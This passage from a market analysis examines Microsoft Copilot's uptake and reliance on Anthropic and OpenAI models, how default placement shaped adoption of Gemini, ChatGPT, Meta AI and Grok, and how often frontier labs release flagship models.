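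The models Microsoft released next suggest that the second reason mattered. In June 2026 it presented seven MAI models, including its first reasoning model and several for speech and images. Some were very good at narrow tasks. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 came third in Artificial Analysis' speech transcription ranking, and MAI-Image-2.5 came second for image editing on the leaderboard formerly called LMArena. Neither result shows that Microsoft can build a frontier model for general work.

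In July, Microsoft began using its own MAI models for some features that had run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's. According to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, it chose features where its models cost less or where customers' data had to stay in a particular country. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most of Copilot's traffic.

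Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) explains how the lab made a model for Excel by giving a small programming model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, further reinforcement learning in a practice version of Excel. The finished model can run on older chips, which frees the newest ones for other work. Microsoft says users rate it level with GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks. But those are usually the easier ones, where a small model has the best chance of matching a large one, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it would handle a complicated financial spreadsheet.

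### How Copilot works inside Office

Copilot can draw on a company's own records, while a chatbot on a website has only what the user types or uploads. When an employee asks where a client project stands, for example, Copilot searches the company's email, chats, files and meeting notes for relevant passages, leaving out anything the employee doesn't have permission to open. It then sends the question and the passages to a language model, which writes the answer.

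Copilot can give a wrong answer even if its model is excellent. If the search picks up last month's draft and misses the final version, the model will accurately summarize the wrong document. Many companies also have old files that anyone on staff can open but nobody would normally find, and Copilot can easily find them. Careful companies review their file permissions before they switch Copilot on, which slows down the purchase.

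Copilot can also change documents. In its newer "agent mode", the model chooses a step, such as adding a column of formulas, Excel carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Small mistakes spread quickly this way. If a formula leaves out one row of a budget, every total and chart that depends on it will be wrong, and the user may not notice.

This design is Microsoft's main advantage from owning Office. The customer's documents are already in Office, and its security staff have already approved Microsoft as a supplier. A rival has to persuade each company to connect its files to a new service. However, access to those documents doesn't make the model any better at arithmetic or page layout.

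### The "heresy" of paying Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and handled Excel and PowerPoint tasks poorly, as Holmes reported in *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, proposed to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company buy models from Anthropic.

Using Anthropic's models in Office was "heresy" at the time, Lamanna says in Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that retells Holmes' article. Anthropic was OpenAI's main competitor, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra charge. Judson Althoff, who ran Microsoft's commercial business, objected to the price of Anthropic's models. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which they did better at the mathematics needed in Excel and made better-looking slides. Microsoft added them to Office that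 September.

Lamanna called the old arrangement "model monogamy". Engineers who work with a single model write instructions and checks that suit its habits, and many of these stop working properly when they switch models. The longer Microsoft relied on OpenAI alone, the harder it would have been to switch. In that sense, the early access that had put Copilot ahead later slowed its improvement.

Microsoft also needed to fix how Copilot's teams were organized. Developers in the Windows and Office groups worked on it separately until Nadella put thousands of them under Lamanna a few months later, according to 爱范儿's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026). In June 2026 Microsoft was still merging the teams behind its consumer and business assistants. It gave that job to Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had been at Microsoft for a year, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap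 exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*.

Lamanna now runs Office and is a possible successor to Nadella, so he benefits from an account in which he was right and his colleagues were wrong. Microsoft's spending is better evidence. It is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year for models to use in Copilot, although it can use OpenAI's for free. It probably wouldn't do that if customers couldn't tell the difference between the two companies' models.

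### Seats bought and seats used

Microsoft sells Copilot to businesses mostly by the seat, which is one employee's subscription. When it went on sale in November 2023, a seat cost $30 a month on top of the price of Office. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats, at a time when businesses were paying for about 450 million seats of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Office. By October, Copilot had more than 30 million corporate users, according to Parekh, and Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats, according to Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*. The share that pays for Copilot is therefore

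January 2026: 15 / 450 ≈ 3.3%

October 2026: 30 / 470 ≈ 6.4%

The second figure depends on "corporate users" meaning paid seats. That is likely, since the number is about twice January's. Microsoft gave no new count with its results for the September quarter, as Millward (2026) noted in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

Some of the growth in Copilot seats comes from bundling. Microsoft's new E7 license combines Copilot with security software and tools for managing agents, and companies already pay for millions of E7 seats. A company that bought E7 mainly for the security software would still be counted as having Copilot seats.

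Employers also decide whether to buy seats, but employees decide whether to use them. Nadella told investors that daily users had risen by almost 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, so daily use has probably grown faster than the number of seats. But without a starting figure, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether most paid seats are used on a typical day. Even satisfied customers haven't bought Copilot for every employee. AT&T, for example, relies on it for most of its personal office automation but has about 18,000 seats for well over 100,000 employees.

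In the larger of two trials the British government ran in late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months and then surveyed them. The civil servants estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it. Over 21 working days, that comes to about nine hours. If employers believed they could get nine hours of an employee's time for $30, far more than 6% of seats would have Copilot.

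The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at 1,000 licenses. Most went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department combined usage records with diaries, interviews and observed tasks. Users averaged only 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, and no more than 7% of license holders used it in Excel on any day. People summarized emails and meetings faster. In the observed tasks, they made slides faster but less well, and they analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without Copilot. About 72% were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive.

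Both trials have limits. People are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken, volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, and only a few people did the observed tasks. The models have also improved a great deal since 2024. But customers were complaining about the same weakness in Excel and PowerPoint several months later.

A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence of a smaller effect. Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), followed more than 7,000 workers at dozens of companies for six months, half of whom were randomly chosen to get Copilot. Those workers spent over an hour a week less on email than the others, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. Some of the researchers worked at Microsoft, though random selection leaves less room for bias than a survey does. Because the experiment measured how people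 spent their time, it couldn't show whether their work got better.

### How GitHub Copilot lost its lead

GitHub Copilot had an even better start than the Office version. It began by suggesting the next few lines of code as a programmer typed, and for a while it had little serious competition. Then programmers began handing whole tasks to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor's built-in agents.

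Microsoft's GitHub announced an agent mode in February 2025, the same month Anthropic first released Claude Code. But Anthropic and OpenAI could develop their models and coding tools together, while GitHub had to build its tool around models that other companies had trained. This probably explains more of the difference in results than timing does.

Claude Code overtook GitHub Copilot in revenue within about a year. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 4.7 million paying GitHub Copilot subscribers, 75% more than a year earlier, but the market for AI coding tools grew much faster. At list prices of $10 to $39 a month, those subscribers would bring in $0.6 billion to $2.2 billion a year. In February, Anthropic said Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion.

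GitHub has responded by letting customers run Claude and Codex as agents on its own site. It also offers MAI-Code-1-Flash. Microsoft says programmers accept that model's suggestions about 10% more often than those of GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Those are small, cheap models, so the comparison doesn't show how Microsoft's model would do against the large ones programmers use for hard tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft was trying to reduce its own employees' use of Claude (Hale, 2026, *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*). It wanted to rely less on outside AI, but it would not have needed to discourage Claude if its staff had already preferred Copilot.

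### One app and two kinds of price

In September 2026 Microsoft combined its assistants in a single Copilot app that includes AI coding, always-on agents and full versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*). Two of its main features follow rivals' ideas. Copilot Cowork resembles Anthropic's Claude Cowork, and Autopilot, an agent that runs continuously in the background, is similar to a program called OpenClaw.

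Microsoft kept its per-seat price but began charging for the newer agent features by use, according to LeMagIT's *Microsoft unifie les capacités de Copilot et scinde son modèle tarifaire* (2026). A flat price works badly for agents. If an employee asked ten short questions a day and each cost Microsoft one cent to answer, Microsoft would spend about $2 a month on a $30 seat. If a colleague with a seat at the same price gave an agent 20 long jobs in a month, at $5 each, Microsoft would spend $100. Microsoft's marketing chief for workplace AI argued in *Building the system for AI at work* (Spataro, 2026) that such jobs vary too much in length for a flat fee to cover them.

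Customers now have to predict a bill that used to be fixed. On December 1, Microsoft switched on usage-based billing by default for small and midsize businesses, with a limit of 4,000 credits per user per month that customers can change or set to zero. If a credit still costs one cent, as it did when Microsoft introduced credits, 4,000 credits come to $40, more than the original price of a seat. The number of customers using credits rose by more than 75% between July and September, but Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, still expects office workers to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers did.

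At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft presented Copilot as the "new OS for work" (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*). People could now open Word inside Copilot, which they had mostly used as a panel inside Word. Nadella also had to apologize for an outage and said, "I know we have work to do" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*). Reliability will matter more if people start and finish their work in Copilot.

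### Can Microsoft do without the best model?

Microsoft argues that it doesn't need to build the best model if it can choose among everyone's and keep the customer. Spataro points out that the leading labs keep overtaking each other and that models trained in different ways make different mistakes. Copilot's research tool already makes use of those differences by having Claude check the work of OpenAI's model. Microsoft found that a company relying entirely on one lab in 2024 would have had the wrong supplier for some of its work by 2025.

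In practice, a small Microsoft model called a router reads each request and picks the cheapest model that it expects to do the job well. Nadella said 90% of Copilot requests now go through this automatic mode. If a share *s* of requests can go to a small model, the average cost is

s × cost of small model + (1 − s) × cost of large model

With 70% of requests going to a model that costs 1 cent per request and the rest to one that costs 10 cents, the average is 3.7 cents, 63% less than always using the large one. But when the router wrongly sends a hard request to the small model, the user gets a poor answer and will probably blame Copilot.

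The margins look good so far. At $30 a month each, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, and the bill from Anthropic is about 19% of that. Discounts push the real share higher, and Microsoft also pays for the chips that run OpenAI's models. But Microsoft can afford this, since it kept about half of its revenue as operating profit last quarter. It can also move work to another supplier. When OpenAI's models caught up with Anthropic's in 2026, Lamanna shifted more of agent mode to OpenAI, whose models cost Microsoft nothing beyond the computing power.

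Copilot has done less for Microsoft's growth than Azure has. Revenue from Microsoft 365's business cloud services rose 17% in the third quarter of 2026 (杨, 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*). That is about the same rate as a year earlier, even though Copilot seats had more than doubled since January. Azure grew 48%. Nadella told investors that selling AI to ordinary companies was "a decadelong thing", and that selling capacity to "like four customers" wasn't a real business. OpenAI alone had provided nearly a quarter of Azure's revenue in the previous fiscal year. Still, businesses are not leaving Office. They paid for about 20 million more seats in October than in January, so Microsoft has time to improve Copilot.

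Microsoft's weak point is its dependence on other companies' models, especially Anthropic's. Its license guarantees it OpenAI's models through 2032, and if ChatGPT takes customers from Copilot, Microsoft gets some of the money back through its stake in OpenAI and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It has no similar protection against Anthropic, which could raise its prices or keep its strongest models for its own products. Microsoft's own MAI models offer little protection because they can take over only the easier work. If Anthropic pulled clearly ahead at office tasks again, Microsoft would have to pay Anthropic's price or offer its customers a worse product.

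Anthropic also sells directly to those customers, with features that let people use Claude inside Office to sort email and do other work. Its latest push alarmed investors in November 2026. Holmes reported in *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* that, according to Microsoft's internal data, use of these features was stalling against Copilot. If that holds, owning Office does protect Copilot from a rival with better models. But the data cover only what people do inside Microsoft's programs, so an employee who has Claude build a spreadsheet in Anthropic's own app, and opens Excel only to check it, wouldn't be counted as a Claude user.

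## When do existing users and default placement win an AI market?

Microsoft could put Copilot in front of nearly everyone who uses Office at work, but about 6% of business seats have a paid subscription to it. Google has done better with consumers. Its Gemini app, which comes with most new Android phones, grew from 650 million monthly users in October 2025 to more than a billion in August 2026. Placement works when the assistant is good enough for the task, the task suits the product people are already using, and they can easily switch to the assistant. But ChatGPT, which started without existing users or default placement, still has the most regular users.

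### From reach to paying users

The number of people who pay for a consumer product is the result of four steps:

paying users = people reached × share who try it × share who return × share who pay

Suppose a large company adds an assistant to an app with 2 billion users, while a startup's chatbot has reached 200 million people through news stories and friends. Each share applies to the people who remain after the previous step. All the numbers are invented.

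| | Built-in assistant | Startup's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 2 billion | 200 million |
| Try it | 20%, or 400 million | 60%, or 120 million |
| Return regularly | 10%, or 40 million | 50%, or 60 million |
| Pay | 2%, or 0.8 million | 8%, or 4.8 million |

The large company has ten times the startup's reach but ends up with two thirds as many regular users and a sixth as many paying ones. If it improved its assistant enough for 15% of those who try it to return, it would have as many regular users as the startup. Each percentage point increase in the share who return adds 4 million regular users for the large company and 1.2 million for the startup. Wider reach therefore lets a large company gain more users from the same improvement, though reach alone doesn't improve the product.

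Companies rarely publish all four numbers. They usually give a monthly count, which combines people who tried a product once with people who use it every day.

### Gemini's billion and ChatGPT's

Google announced on August 11 that Gemini had reached a billion monthly users. OpenAI counts weekly users, and it told The Verge that ChatGPT had reached a billion a week in July, according to The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users*. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hoped to reach that number seven months earlier. By early December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, including more than 100 million who paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

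A weekly count is harder to raise than a monthly one. Suppose that 400 million of Gemini's billion users open it every week and the other 600 million open it once a month. About 7/30 of the occasional users, or 140 million, would open it in any given week, for a weekly count of 540 million. Google hasn't published a weekly figure, and the real one could be well above or below that.

In August, Gemini seemed to be growing faster. ChatGPT had taken five months to go from 900 million weekly users to a billion, while Gemini had added about 50 million monthly users in a few weeks. But ChatGPT then gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of OpenAI's product managers. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Alphabet still put Gemini at "1B+" in late October.

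Gemini's billion monthly users are those of the app and its website, so the count leaves out people who use Gemini only in Gmail, Docs or Search. But SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) points out that Google hasn't defined an active user, and that Gemini has been replacing Google Assistant, the older voice helper on Android phones. Some people who used to ask Assistant to set a timer now presumably ask Gemini, and Google may count them. That would fit Google's statement that 63% of users talk to the app.

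Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports more than 100 million active users on iPhones and iPads. This figure depends less on placement, because Apple doesn't install Gemini on those devices and users had to download it. Google could still advertise it to them in Gmail, Chrome and Search, which many iPhone owners use. In *追平OpenAI！Gemini月活用户突破10亿，为谷歌史上增速最快产品*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 赵 infers that the great majority of Gemini's users are on Android. That is probably right, though some people use the website on a computer.

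### What outside measurements show

Independent figures, mostly from the United States, suggest that Google's gains are real. Comscore, which measures online audiences, estimated that Gemini's share of Americans' prompts to seven assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Prompt counts are better evidence than user counts because they reflect how much people use each product. Rijo notes that Comscore gave no panel size or margin of error, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such large changes.

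Google made these gains while its models were slipping behind the leaders' in coding. Most people who ask a chatbot about a recipe or a rash don't need the best coding agent, so Gemini was evidently good enough for them. Its conversations weren't noticeably shallower either. In March, people sent an average of 4.6 prompts per conversation on Gemini, 4.9 on ChatGPT and 7.1 on Copilot, according to Comscore. (Copilot's higher number could mean harder tasks or worse first answers.)

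The next table combines Pew Research Center's survey *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) with Comscore's count of desktop visitors.

| Assistant | US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | US desktop visitors, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 33.9 million |
| Gemini | 24% | 10.7 million |
| Copilot | 17% | 5.0 million |
| Meta AI | 14% | – |
| Grok | 8% | 1.7 million |
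| Claude | 6% | 2.7 million |

ChatGPT had 1.8 times as many users as Gemini in the survey but 3.2 times as many desktop visitors. Gemini's strength on Android phones explains some of that difference. The survey also counts occasional users, and Gemini may have more of them.

Built-in assistants are hard to count, even for specialists. Comscore's *AI Assistants Head into 2026 on a High Note* gave Copilot 33.4 million desktop visitors in December 2025, more than six times its figure for March 2026. The gap probably arose because the December ranking, which covered "AI assistants", included some of the places where Copilot appears inside other Microsoft products, and the March ranking of "consumer AI chatbots" left them out. People would have noticed if Copilot had lost most of its users over the winter, and its March figure was 44% higher than February's.

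### AI answers inside Search

Google reaches its largest AI audience through Search, where people don't have to open an assistant. AI Overviews are short summaries that Google places above the links for many searches, while AI Mode is a view within Search for longer questions and follow-ups. In May 2026, Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

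Those users aren't comparable with ChatGPT's. Someone who sees an Overview typed a question into Google, and Google added a summary, so the count mostly reflects how many people search. Someone who opens ChatGPT has chosen it for a task. If Google removed Overviews, most of the 2.5 billion would click on a link instead, whereas a regular ChatGPT user who lost access would probably look for another chatbot. AI Mode falls in between, since people have to choose it but are already in Search when they do. Its queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones, according to Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

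AI Overviews can still hurt ChatGPT, because a person who gets a good answer in Search has less reason to go elsewhere. According to Xinhua, Pichai said in October that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Google may still have lost some traffic. OpenAI says the volume of search-like questions on ChatGPT is about 20% of Google's, counting each time a question leads ChatGPT to search the web.

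Google's reach has helped it keep people in Search, but the company hasn't yet found a way to make as much money from an AI answer as from a page of links. Growth in search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, partly because AI Mode earns less than ordinary search, according to *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* (Southern, 2026).

### Google's models in Apple's Siri

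In January 2026, Apple agreed to base its next AI models on Gemini, including those behind a new version of Siri. Apple had concluded that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for its models, according to a joint statement published by Google (2026). The new Siri reached the public in September, as AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) reported.

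The agreement puts Google's technology on a huge number of phones but gives Google few of the usual benefits of distribution. People talk to Siri, and Google doesn't receive their data, as AppleInsider explained. If Apple changed suppliers, many users might not notice. Apple's new Siri app also lets people switch quickly from Siri to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*).

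In the deals between Apple and Google, the company that pays keeps the audience. Apple was expected to pay Google around $1 billion a year to use Gemini models in Siri, according to reports cited in The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models*. That is about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue. In search, Google is the one paying. A US court found that it was spending $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones, with much of the money going to Apple. Google keeps the user and the advertising revenue in search, but with Siri it is a supplier. It won the Siri contract, and the distribution that came with it, on the strength of its models, two months after Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead. Its own reach had little to do with it.

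### Meta AI and Grok inside social apps

Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, then released a separate Meta AI app in April 2025. A month later Zuckerberg told shareholders that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across all these apps. Several of the apps use the same bar for search and Meta AI, so people can start a conversation with it while looking for something else.

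Most American Facebook users don't seem to think of themselves as Meta AI users. About 70% of American adults use Facebook, but only 14% told Pew Research Center that they ever use Meta AI, which is at most one in five Facebook users. The separate Meta AI app has a much smaller audience. Comscore counted 1.3 million American mobile users for Meta's assistant in December 2025, presumably in that app, compared with 34.5 million for ChatGPT. Pew's 14% represents nearly 40 million adults, so almost all of Meta AI's use must happen inside apps that people opened for another reason.

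That is fine for some tasks, such as asking for a birthday picture or a restaurant suggestion without leaving a WhatsApp group. But few people would think of opening Instagram to work through a contract or plan a budget, and those are the tasks that lead people to pay for an assistant. Meta's Muse assistant, launched in September 2026, is a more serious attempt to handle such tasks.

Grok's best feature on X also depends on its setting, because anyone who doubts a post can tag Grok beneath it and get a public reply. xAI said in January 2026 that X and Grok together had about 600 million monthly users, but most of those people may only read posts, so the figure is of little use for judging Grok. Outside estimates of Grok's own audience vary widely. Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Apptopia put Grok's share of the chatbot app market at 15.2% in early 2026, up from 1.6% a year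 earlier. Yet Grok had only a twentieth of ChatGPT's desktop visitors in March. It probably does best on phones, where X's users already are.

### What a default does to people's choices

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers. A browser extension recorded their searches for up to two months. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of three treatments.

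| Treatment | What the researchers asked of Google users | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Choose a default search engine | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Paid trial | Use Bing for 14 days, usually for $10, then choose again | At $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Changed default | Make Bing the default for two days for $10, with no later reminder | 81% accepted; Bing's share among them was 66% after a week and 46% after two months |

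Asking people to choose a search engine changed almost nothing. But about 19% of people offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks (58% × 33%) chose to keep it afterward, sixteen times the share among those who were only asked to choose. Two thirds of them said it was better than they had expected. Being the default therefore protects Google mainly by keeping people from finding out what the alternative is like.

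Forgetfulness also kept some people on Bing. Among those still using it long after the two days ended, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

Allcott and colleagues then used the results to estimate that Bing's share of the whole American desktop market would rise from 11% to 24% without switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs about quality, though most people would still choose Google. They also estimated that if Bing were the default in every browser, it would gain 39 percentage points, but consumers would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 each a year, because many would be stuck with a search engine they liked less. A default can therefore win a large share of a market for a worse product, at least for a while.

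Some of the researchers have worked for Microsoft or consulted for Google, and Microsoft supplied Bing data. The volunteers were richer and better educated than the average American, and none of the tests took place on phones. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes a similar experiment that includes iPhones, where changing a setting may be harder.

Defaults probably matter less for AI assistants than for search engines. In the experiment, a $1 payment raised Bing's share among Google users to 31% for two weeks, which implies that many people saw little difference between the two. By contrast, someone who asks an assistant for a cover letter can see at once whether the letter is any good. But once an assistant has stored months of conversations and facts about its user, leaving it takes more effort than changing search engines. That favors whichever assistant a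 person used first, which for most people was ChatGPT.

### Why Bing's chatbot didn't take users from Google

Microsoft had both default placement and a better model when it relaunched Bing in February 2023. Bing was the default search engine in Edge, the browser that comes with Windows, and its new chatbot ran on GPT-4 before OpenAI released it to the public. A month later, Microsoft announced that Bing had 100 million daily users and that about a third of the people testing the new version were new to Bing.

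Bing's share of searches rose by less than one percentage point and ended 2023 at about 3.4%, according to the traffic firm StatCounter. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) puts Google's share of the world's searches that year at 92%.

Microsoft made its Bing chatbot needlessly hard to reach. It started with a waiting list, required people to use Edge, and limited each chat to a few questions after some strange early conversations. People who wanted a chatbot could use ChatGPT instead. The larger problem was that most searches are attempts to find a website, a shop or a simple fact, and Google already handled those well, so a much better chatbot gave people little reason to switch search engines. Google later avoided this problem by adding AI Overviews to searches people were already making.

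### The limits that courts and regulators have set

In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying for default placement. The judge announced remedies in September 2025 and applied several of them to AI. Google cannot sign exclusive deals to distribute Gemini or require phone makers to install Gemini to get its app store. It can still pay for placement, but Kandula and colleagues note that default agreements can last no more than a year. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors.

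The yearly limit could matter more for assistants than for search, because assistants' quality changes so quickly that a phone maker may well want a different one twelve months later. A rival such as OpenAI can now bid each time a contract expires. The data sharing will probably have less effect. Allcott and colleagues estimated that having all of Google's data would raise the share of Bing's results that people click on only from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they consider this the most speculative part of their work. The remedies also still let Google put Gemini on its own phones and in its own search engine.

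European regulators have concentrated on WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority opened a case in July 2025 because Meta had added Meta AI to the app without asking users. That October, Meta changed its terms to ban other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp starting in January 2026, arguing that they strained a system meant for businesses to message their customers. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. In December 2025, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy during its investigation, and the European Commission opened its own case.

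The ban was a more serious restriction than the Meta AI button, which most American adults apparently ignore. When a company removes the alternatives, people can no longer compare its assistant with a rival's in the same app, and the search experiment suggests that such comparisons change people's minds.

### When distribution works

How good an assistant has to be depends on what people use it for. Although Gemini did not have the best model, it gained users in the first half of 2026 because it could handle everyday questions. The same models were not good enough for professional programmers, and Google's reach did little to win them over. Default placement seems to make up for a difference in quality that users hardly notice, as between search engines, but not for one that loses them an hour of work.

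The host product matters because it determines what people are trying to do when they come across the assistant. Search is close to ideal because people arrive with a question. A messaging app suits quick requests, and a word processor suits editing. Bing's chatbot was good but in the wrong place, and Meta AI has probably had some of the same trouble.

Easy switching helps a large company that arrives late, because people can try its assistant without giving up the one they have. Pew Research Center's figures for individual chatbots, including 3% for Character.AI, add up to 116% of American adults even though many adults use none, so many people must use more than one. This helped Gemini catch up, but it also means its new users may still do their most important work in ChatGPT.

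The case for distribution is weakest when it comes to payment. About 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, while Google gives no number for Gemini. Rijo reported that on October 9 Google removed its stronger models from free accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite, its cheapest. If free users stay anyway, placement is doing more than quality to keep them. If many leave for ChatGPT, that will show how many of Google's billion users depended on free access to a good model.

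## What does release pace do to quality, adoption and safety testing?

Gemini passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, during a gap of almost nine months between Google's flagship models, so a slow release pace evidently did little harm with ordinary chatbot users. Pace seems to matter more at the frontier, where Anthropic and OpenAI have each released a new flagship about every ten weeks. But frequent releases are probably more a result of good research than a cause of it. Google and xAI were both late with safety documents in 2025, when they had just released models close to the best available.

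### Counting flagships

The table below counts a release if the company presented the model as its strongest for general work and let the public or outside developers use it. It excludes previews for selected partners, updates that kept a model's name, and versions made only for coding. Dates come from the launch announcements, such as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

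| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 24; Opus 4, May 22; Opus 4.1, Aug 5; Sonnet 4.5, Sep 29; Opus 4.5, Nov 24 | Opus 4.6, Feb 5; Opus 4.7, Apr 16; Opus 4.8, May 28; Fable 5, Jun 9; Fable 5.1, Sep 1; Fable 5.2, Nov 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, Feb 27; o3, Apr 16; GPT-5, Aug 7; GPT-5.1, Nov 12; GPT-5.2, Dec 11 | GPT-5.4, Mar 5; GPT-5.5, Apr 23; GPT-5.6, Jul 9; GPT-6 Astra, Sep 3; GPT-6.2 Astra, Nov 17 |
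| xAI | Grok 3, Feb 17; Grok 4, Jul 9; Grok 4.1, Nov 17 | Grok 4.20, Feb; Grok 4.3, Apr; Grok 4.5, Jul 8; Grok 4.6, Aug 12; Grok 4.7, autumn |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Feb 5; 2.5 Pro, Mar 25; 3 Pro, Nov 18 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 19; Gemini 4 Carbon, Nov 10 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, Apr 5 | Muse Spark, Apr 8; 1.1, Jul 9; 1.2, Aug 5; 1.3, early Sep; Muse Wonder, Oct 12 |
| Microsoft | MAI-1-preview, Aug 28 | First MAI reasoning model, Jun |

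Some release dates are a matter of judgment. The September 3 date for GPT-6 Astra is when OpenAI began a phased rollout (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), and most subscribers got the model some days later. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is left out because only security specialists could use it at first.

The median interval is a poor summary of these records. Meta has the shortest, at about 40 days, although it went a whole year without releasing a flagship. A better measure is how old a company's newest flagship was on an average day. Long gaps contain more days, so they count for more:

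average age = (sum of the squared intervals) / (2 × sum of the intervals)

| Company | Flagships | Median interval | Average age of newest flagship | Median interval with smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | 70 days | 35 days | Under 60 days |
| OpenAI | 10 | 75 days | 39 days | About 30 days |
| xAI | 8 | About 80 days | About 50 days | About 60 days |
| Google | 5 | 166 days | 107 days | About 50 days |
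| Meta | 6 | About 40 days | About 130 days | About 35 days |
| Microsoft | 2 | – | – | – |

The last column is approximate, because companies release so many small variants that any list of them will be incomplete. Google is by far the slowest of the five if only flagships count, but about as fast as Anthropic once Gemini Flash and similar models are included. These models arguably belong in the count, since Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher on Epoch's index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the flagship Google was selling at the time. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which counts as a flagship here, also came from a cheaper line than Opus, but leaving it out would raise Anthropic's median only to 73 days.

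OpenAI's smaller models also show why observers disagree about pace. On September 3, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' "breakneck pace". OpenAI then added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Less than four weeks after the Constellation article, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) described OpenAI's own releases as "breakneck". GPT-6 Astra came 56 days after GPT-5.6, which was quicker than usual for OpenAI.

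### How frequent releases could help

Each release gives a lab another round of post-training, which is much cheaper than training a new base model. Developers can turn the failures customers complain about into training problems and have a better version ready within weeks. In its announcement, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and that testers found its communication clearer than that of earlier Fable models. Benchmarks may miss faults like slowness and unclear communication that people notice in daily use.

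Developers also switch between companies' models, often by making only a small change to their programs. Each launch is therefore a chance to win customers who are trying out the newest models, and a company that releases nothing new for nine months misses several such chances.

A model can fall far behind the leaders just by aging. If the record on Epoch's index rises at its usual rate of 14 points a year, a model falls 2.7 points further behind in ten weeks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 1.6 points below the record at its release in February 2026 and 7.9 points below it on September 1, 194 days later, so most of the gap between Google's flagship and the leaders opened after its release. At the usual rate, the gap would have grown by 7.4 points in that time, slightly more than the actual 6.3.

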